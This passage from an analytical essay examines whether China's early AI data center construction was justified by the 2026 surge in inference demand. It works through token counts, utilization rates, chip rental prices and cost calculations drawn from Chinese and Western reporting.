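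It is much more likely that leaders doubted that AGI was near, or that larger language models would lead to it. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe held both doubts. MIIT's small projects, the cautious wording of the Five-Year Plan and the emphasis on AI Plus all fit this reading. The main evidence against this is a February 2025 article in the *People's Daily* by Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was in transition from weak to strong AI, but he gave no date, and his laboratory would benefit from more funding.

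Officials could also have expected AGI soon but doubted that public data centers were the place to build it. The Five-Year Plan supports this reading. It calls for the government to buy computing services instead of always owning the machines, and for more use of public cloud services, which Kendra Schaefer interprets as a deliberate move toward large providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes on state-funded projects. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors and was funded entirely by its parent company, High-Flyer, had just given officials a good reason for this approach.

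This doubt applies best to the centers that were most often idle, which belonged to cities or counties and had a few hundred or a thousand accelerators. Anyone who knew what frontier training required would not have used them for it, even an official who was certain that AGI would arrive by 2030. The doubt does not apply to everything the state owns, since China Mobile and China Telecom have large clusters and have trained large models.

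## Did the rise in demand in 2026 justify the early building?

By April 2026 Chinese AI companies were short of computing power and turning customers away. Some of the early data centers filled up as a result, but most of the new work went to machines installed after the glut. Many small centers were still idle in November.

### How fast demand grew

Chinese officials measure demand for AI in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a short word or part of one. Chinese models handled about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and about 500 trillion in June 2026, a 5,000-fold increase, according to figures from a supercomputing conference cited in *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026).

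A change in counting may explain part of that rise. A statistics official put daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens in March, up over 40 percent since the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026). Use would have had to grow about 3.6-fold in the next three months. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, could account for some of the jump. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that they repeatedly read context and call tools. But rereading the same text can take much less computing than reading it the first time, so token counts probably overstate how much the need for chips has grown.

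A rough calculation shows what 500 trillion tokens would require. A model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. Suppose that the average model uses 30 billion parameters at a time, and that accelerators reach 30 percent of their rated speed:

500 trillion × 2 × 30 billion / 86,400 seconds / 0.30 ≈ 1,160 EFLOPS

That is about half of China's AI compute, which 新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) puts at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June. On the same assumptions, processing the 100 billion daily tokens of early 2024 took only about 230 PFLOPS, and the Wuhan AI Computing Center alone had 400 PFLOPS that September. Even if the assumptions are off by a factor of ten, there was almost no inference demand when local governments were ordering their accelerators.

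Companies also limited sales because of the shortage. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu AI cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January, and that Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April. Chip rents rose too, so low subscription prices may not fully explain these limits. The monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026).

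Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent Financial Cloud, told the November conference covered by Yicai Global that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie may have been repeating an industry estimate, because 中财网 cites broker research with nearly the same ratio: demand grew by 417 percent and supply by 128 percent. Neither source explains how unmet demand was measured, and Tencent has an interest in reporting high demand because it sells cloud computing. The supply figure is at least plausible, since China's AI compute grew by 146 percent in the year to September, to 2,592 EFLOPS, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

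The large internet companies responded by spending more. Everlyn and colleagues found that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made a combined $20 billion of capital investment in the second quarter, more than double the figure for a year earlier, and that for the first time on record all three had negative free cash flow. Carnegie China cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American companies still outspent the four biggest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one.

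### Two accounts of the same buildings

In September 2026 Everlyn and colleagues wrote that China's AI data centers had filled at remarkable speed, even though vacancy was high and developers were competing heavily on price. They said the market had settled on "two lazy assumptions: China is big, and China is empty." Two landlords, GDS and VNET, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of the year.

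The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist warns that many Chinese data centers could become stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value before they pay for themselves. The article appeared on May 6, 2026, two weeks after Caixin reported a severe shortage, but it still describes demand as weak. Its utilization figures probably date from 2025.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis measures capacity in gigawatts, and even many small centers add little to that total. 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, says that more than half of China's 500 or so operating intelligent computing centers are vacant. Suppose 250 of them were idle and each had 1,000 Ascend 910Bs. Their combined 94 EFLOPS would be only about 4 percent of the country's AI compute in June, so half of the centers could be idle while nearly all of the compute was in use.

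The Strategist and SemiAnalysis disagree more seriously about the west. The Strategist argues that poor connections and a lack of local customers hold western centers back, whereas SemiAnalysis describes large tenants moving inland. Growth in Ulanqab supports SemiAnalysis's account. Its operating and planned capacity reached 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026, according to 赛格大道, who compares this with 1.2 gigawatts in 2025, but the comparison exaggerates the growth because the earlier figure covers only capacity that was already online. Qingyang's installed capacity has also grown quickly, to 306 EFLOPS, nearly all of it for AI, according to 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). The state broadcaster does not say how much of that capacity customers use.

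The national rack-up rate was 71.4 percent at the end of June, well above the 60 percent target for 2025. This supports SemiAnalysis's position on buildings, though about 4.4 million of the country's 15.56 million racks were still empty.

### Which centers filled

Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, an article for the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, that China was short of advanced computing capacity in July 2026 while some lower- and mid-tier capacity sat underused. Liang blames incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling.

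The most detailed breakdown comes from 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱*, a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences:

| Type of center | Reported use |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips | Close to full, with new capacity already booked |
| Smaller chip brands | Mostly idle |
| 10,000 or more accelerators | Rack-up rate above 70%; server utilization 25–40% |
| About 1,000 accelerators, leading projects | Utilization up to 60–85% |
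| About 1,000 accelerators, most state-owned and western projects | Utilization 25–45% |
| Under 500 accelerators | Price war; most lose money |

郭 combines data from several bodies without explaining the method, and the low utilization of the largest clusters is hard to square with reports that the best chips were fully booked. The explanation may be that the rates compare output with rated speed. Zhang Jin, a Tencent Cloud manager, told a Shanghai conference that average GPU utilization in Chinese intelligent computing centers was below 30 percent, and split the figure into two parts. The chips ran at about 60 percent of their potential speed and carried about half of a full load:

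0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

By this measure, even a fully loaded center would reach only 60 percent. Commentators who concluded that 70 percent of the money was wasted therefore counted the effects of slow software as a lack of customers.

Another popular figure, that China used only 36.8 percent of its AI compute in 2025, probably covers only capacity that centers offered to outside customers. 赛格大道 attributes it to CAICT, which counted about 3.8 billion accelerator-hours supplied and 1.4 billion used. About 434,000 accelerators would provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, but IDC counted more than 2.7 million sold in China in 2024 alone. The figure is therefore good evidence that much of the rental market was idle in 2025, but not that most of the country's accelerators were.

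Data center use varied greatly by owner. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the leading internet companies' own clusters were running at full load and that the three state carriers were profitable overall. Traditional data centers, small computing centers and local state-owned platforms accounted for most of the idle capacity. Many of these projects had won approval without a clear idea of who the customers would be. 郭 adds that in the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose by 130 percent and China Telecom's AI computing business grew by 95 percent. So customers seem to be using the carriers' capacity, about which little was known in 2024.

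Some underused centers recovered through better operation. Economic Daily mentions a project where utilization passed 80 percent only after engineers from the original supplier moved in to tune the system. Lotus, the seasoning maker, had customers for 97 percent of its servers by May 2026. These cases show that an early center could recover, but not how many did.

Most of the capacity that served the new demand was new. CAICT counted 788 EFLOPS of AI compute in mid-2025, about 30 percent of the September 2026 total. At least 70 percent of the later total must have come from machines installed after that count, unless officials changed their counting method again. Companies are unlikely to have bought so many new accelerators if the idle ones had suited their needs.

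The national computing network did not keep up with this growth either. Between March and July 2026, the country added about 570,000 PFLOPS of AI compute, but the network's monitoring platform added only about 80,000, reaching 1.45 million (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*).

Some builders were also repeating the old mistake of building ahead of demand. 赛格大道 describes a western computing park that has a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators but has filled less than 20 percent of its racks. In July 2026 a developer in Qingyang broke ground on another center designed for 100,000 accelerators.

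### What two idle years cost

Suppose that an owner buys accelerators that last five years, and that customers use 20 percent of the capacity for the first two years and 80 percent for the next three. Average use is then:

(2 × 20% + 3 × 80%) / 5 = 56 percent

An owner who waited two years and bought the equipment when customers arrived would average 80 percent utilization. If the early buyer paid the same price, its equipment would cost 43 percent more per hour of use.

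Normally the early buyer does even worse, because newer chips do more work for the same money and push down the rent on older ones. The effect is large if rents fall by 25 percent a year:

| Year | Use | Rent for full use | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | 75 | 15 |
| 3 | 80% | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | 80% | 42 | 34 |
| 5 | 80% | 32 | 25 |
| Total | | | 139 |

The same equipment at 80 percent use from the start would earn 244. Because rents are lowest in the years when the equipment is busiest, the early buyer gets only 57 percent of the possible income, compared with 70 percent if rents hold steady.

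The same delay matters much less for a building. If a building lasts 20 years, with 20 percent use for the first two and 80 percent for the other 18, its average use is 74 percent. Sites and grid connections also keep their value, so Sixth Tone's comparison with unused American fiber, which later carried Google and Netflix traffic, is reasonable for them. But older halls may need expensive changes, because a standard rack supplies 2.5 kilowatts and a server with eight H100s draws about 10. CAICT also reports that liquid cooling has become standard in dense AI centers, and many halls from 2022 presumably lack it.

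Nvidia's better chips didn't lose value as chips usually do. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), a server system with H200s cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and, more than a year later, was worth 3 million. These chips were also scarce outside China, where SemiAnalysis found that half of the rental companies it asked were sold out.

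Even so, higher rents would barely have rescued an owner whose servers sat mostly idle for two years. Take the 2.55 million yuan that Lotus agreed to pay for a server in 2024, with rent of 75,000 yuan a month for the first two years and 96,000 afterward:

- First two years: 20% × 24 × 75,000 = 360,000 yuan
- Next three years: 80% × 36 × 96,000 ≈ 2.76 million yuan

The total of about 3.12 million yuan exceeds the purchase price by 570,000. Interest at 4 percent a year on the full price would take 510,000 of that, leaving only 60,000 yuan for power and staff. If the server lasted only three years, it would earn back about half its price. Less popular chips sat idle for the same years, but their rents did not rise.

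Early building would be easier to defend if data centers took a long time to build, but estimates differ. 郭 says construction usually takes two to three years, while Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months. If the shorter estimate is right, a local government that waited for a signed customer would have lost about a year. In 2026 good chips were harder to get than buildings, and having a spare building did not make them easier to get.

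### Did anyone foresee it?

According to 心智观察所, a Chinese commentary account, local governments planned their data centers in 2023 and 2024 around training large models, but most companies wanted to adapt and run existing ones. A county that built for training and later filled its racks with chatbot traffic was lucky, so its success is little evidence that its officials understood the market.

The same mismatch limits what we can learn from the boom about expectations for frontier training. 郭 puts training at only 25 percent of AI compute. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that the China Telecom Research Institute expects inference to reach 80 percent of the market by 2029. Frontier developers also need inference, both for reinforcement learning and to earn money from their models. But an official who expected AI to be as ordinary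 as office software could have predicted heavy inference demand as easily as one who expected AGI.

The published plans do not show that officials expected the 2026 rise in demand. The central plan for 2021 to 2023, as The Strategist summarizes it, aimed for 20 percent annual growth in racks and more than 200 EFLOPS of total compute. Its goal of 60 percent utilization also suggests that planners wanted the centers in use within three years. Planners building for demand in 2026 would have expected several years of low use first.

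Local forecasts were no better. Qingyang planned to add 150,000 racks by the end of 2023, but 央视新闻 reported just over 110,000 in operation in October 2026. If Qingyang is now busy, it is because demand eventually grew enough to use a cluster that was well behind schedule.

Energy planning also changed late. Carnegie China finds that the 2021–2025 plan treated data centers as a kind of new infrastructure, while the energy plan from June 2026 treats computing power as an electricity load that planners must connect to clean power. Officials who had expected the surge would have had good reason to make that change earlier. The NDRC also tightened its scrutiny of new projects in March 2025, about a year before the rationing. This is weaker evidence against foresight, because officials who expected a shortage could still have sensibly wanted to stop bad projects.

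Better evidence would be a government forecast, made between 2021 and 2024, of a large rise in inference by about 2026. Purchase records would also help, since a planner who expected inference would have chosen chips and software that could serve many small users cheaply. A fair test would need records from every center approved in those years, including those that never found customers.
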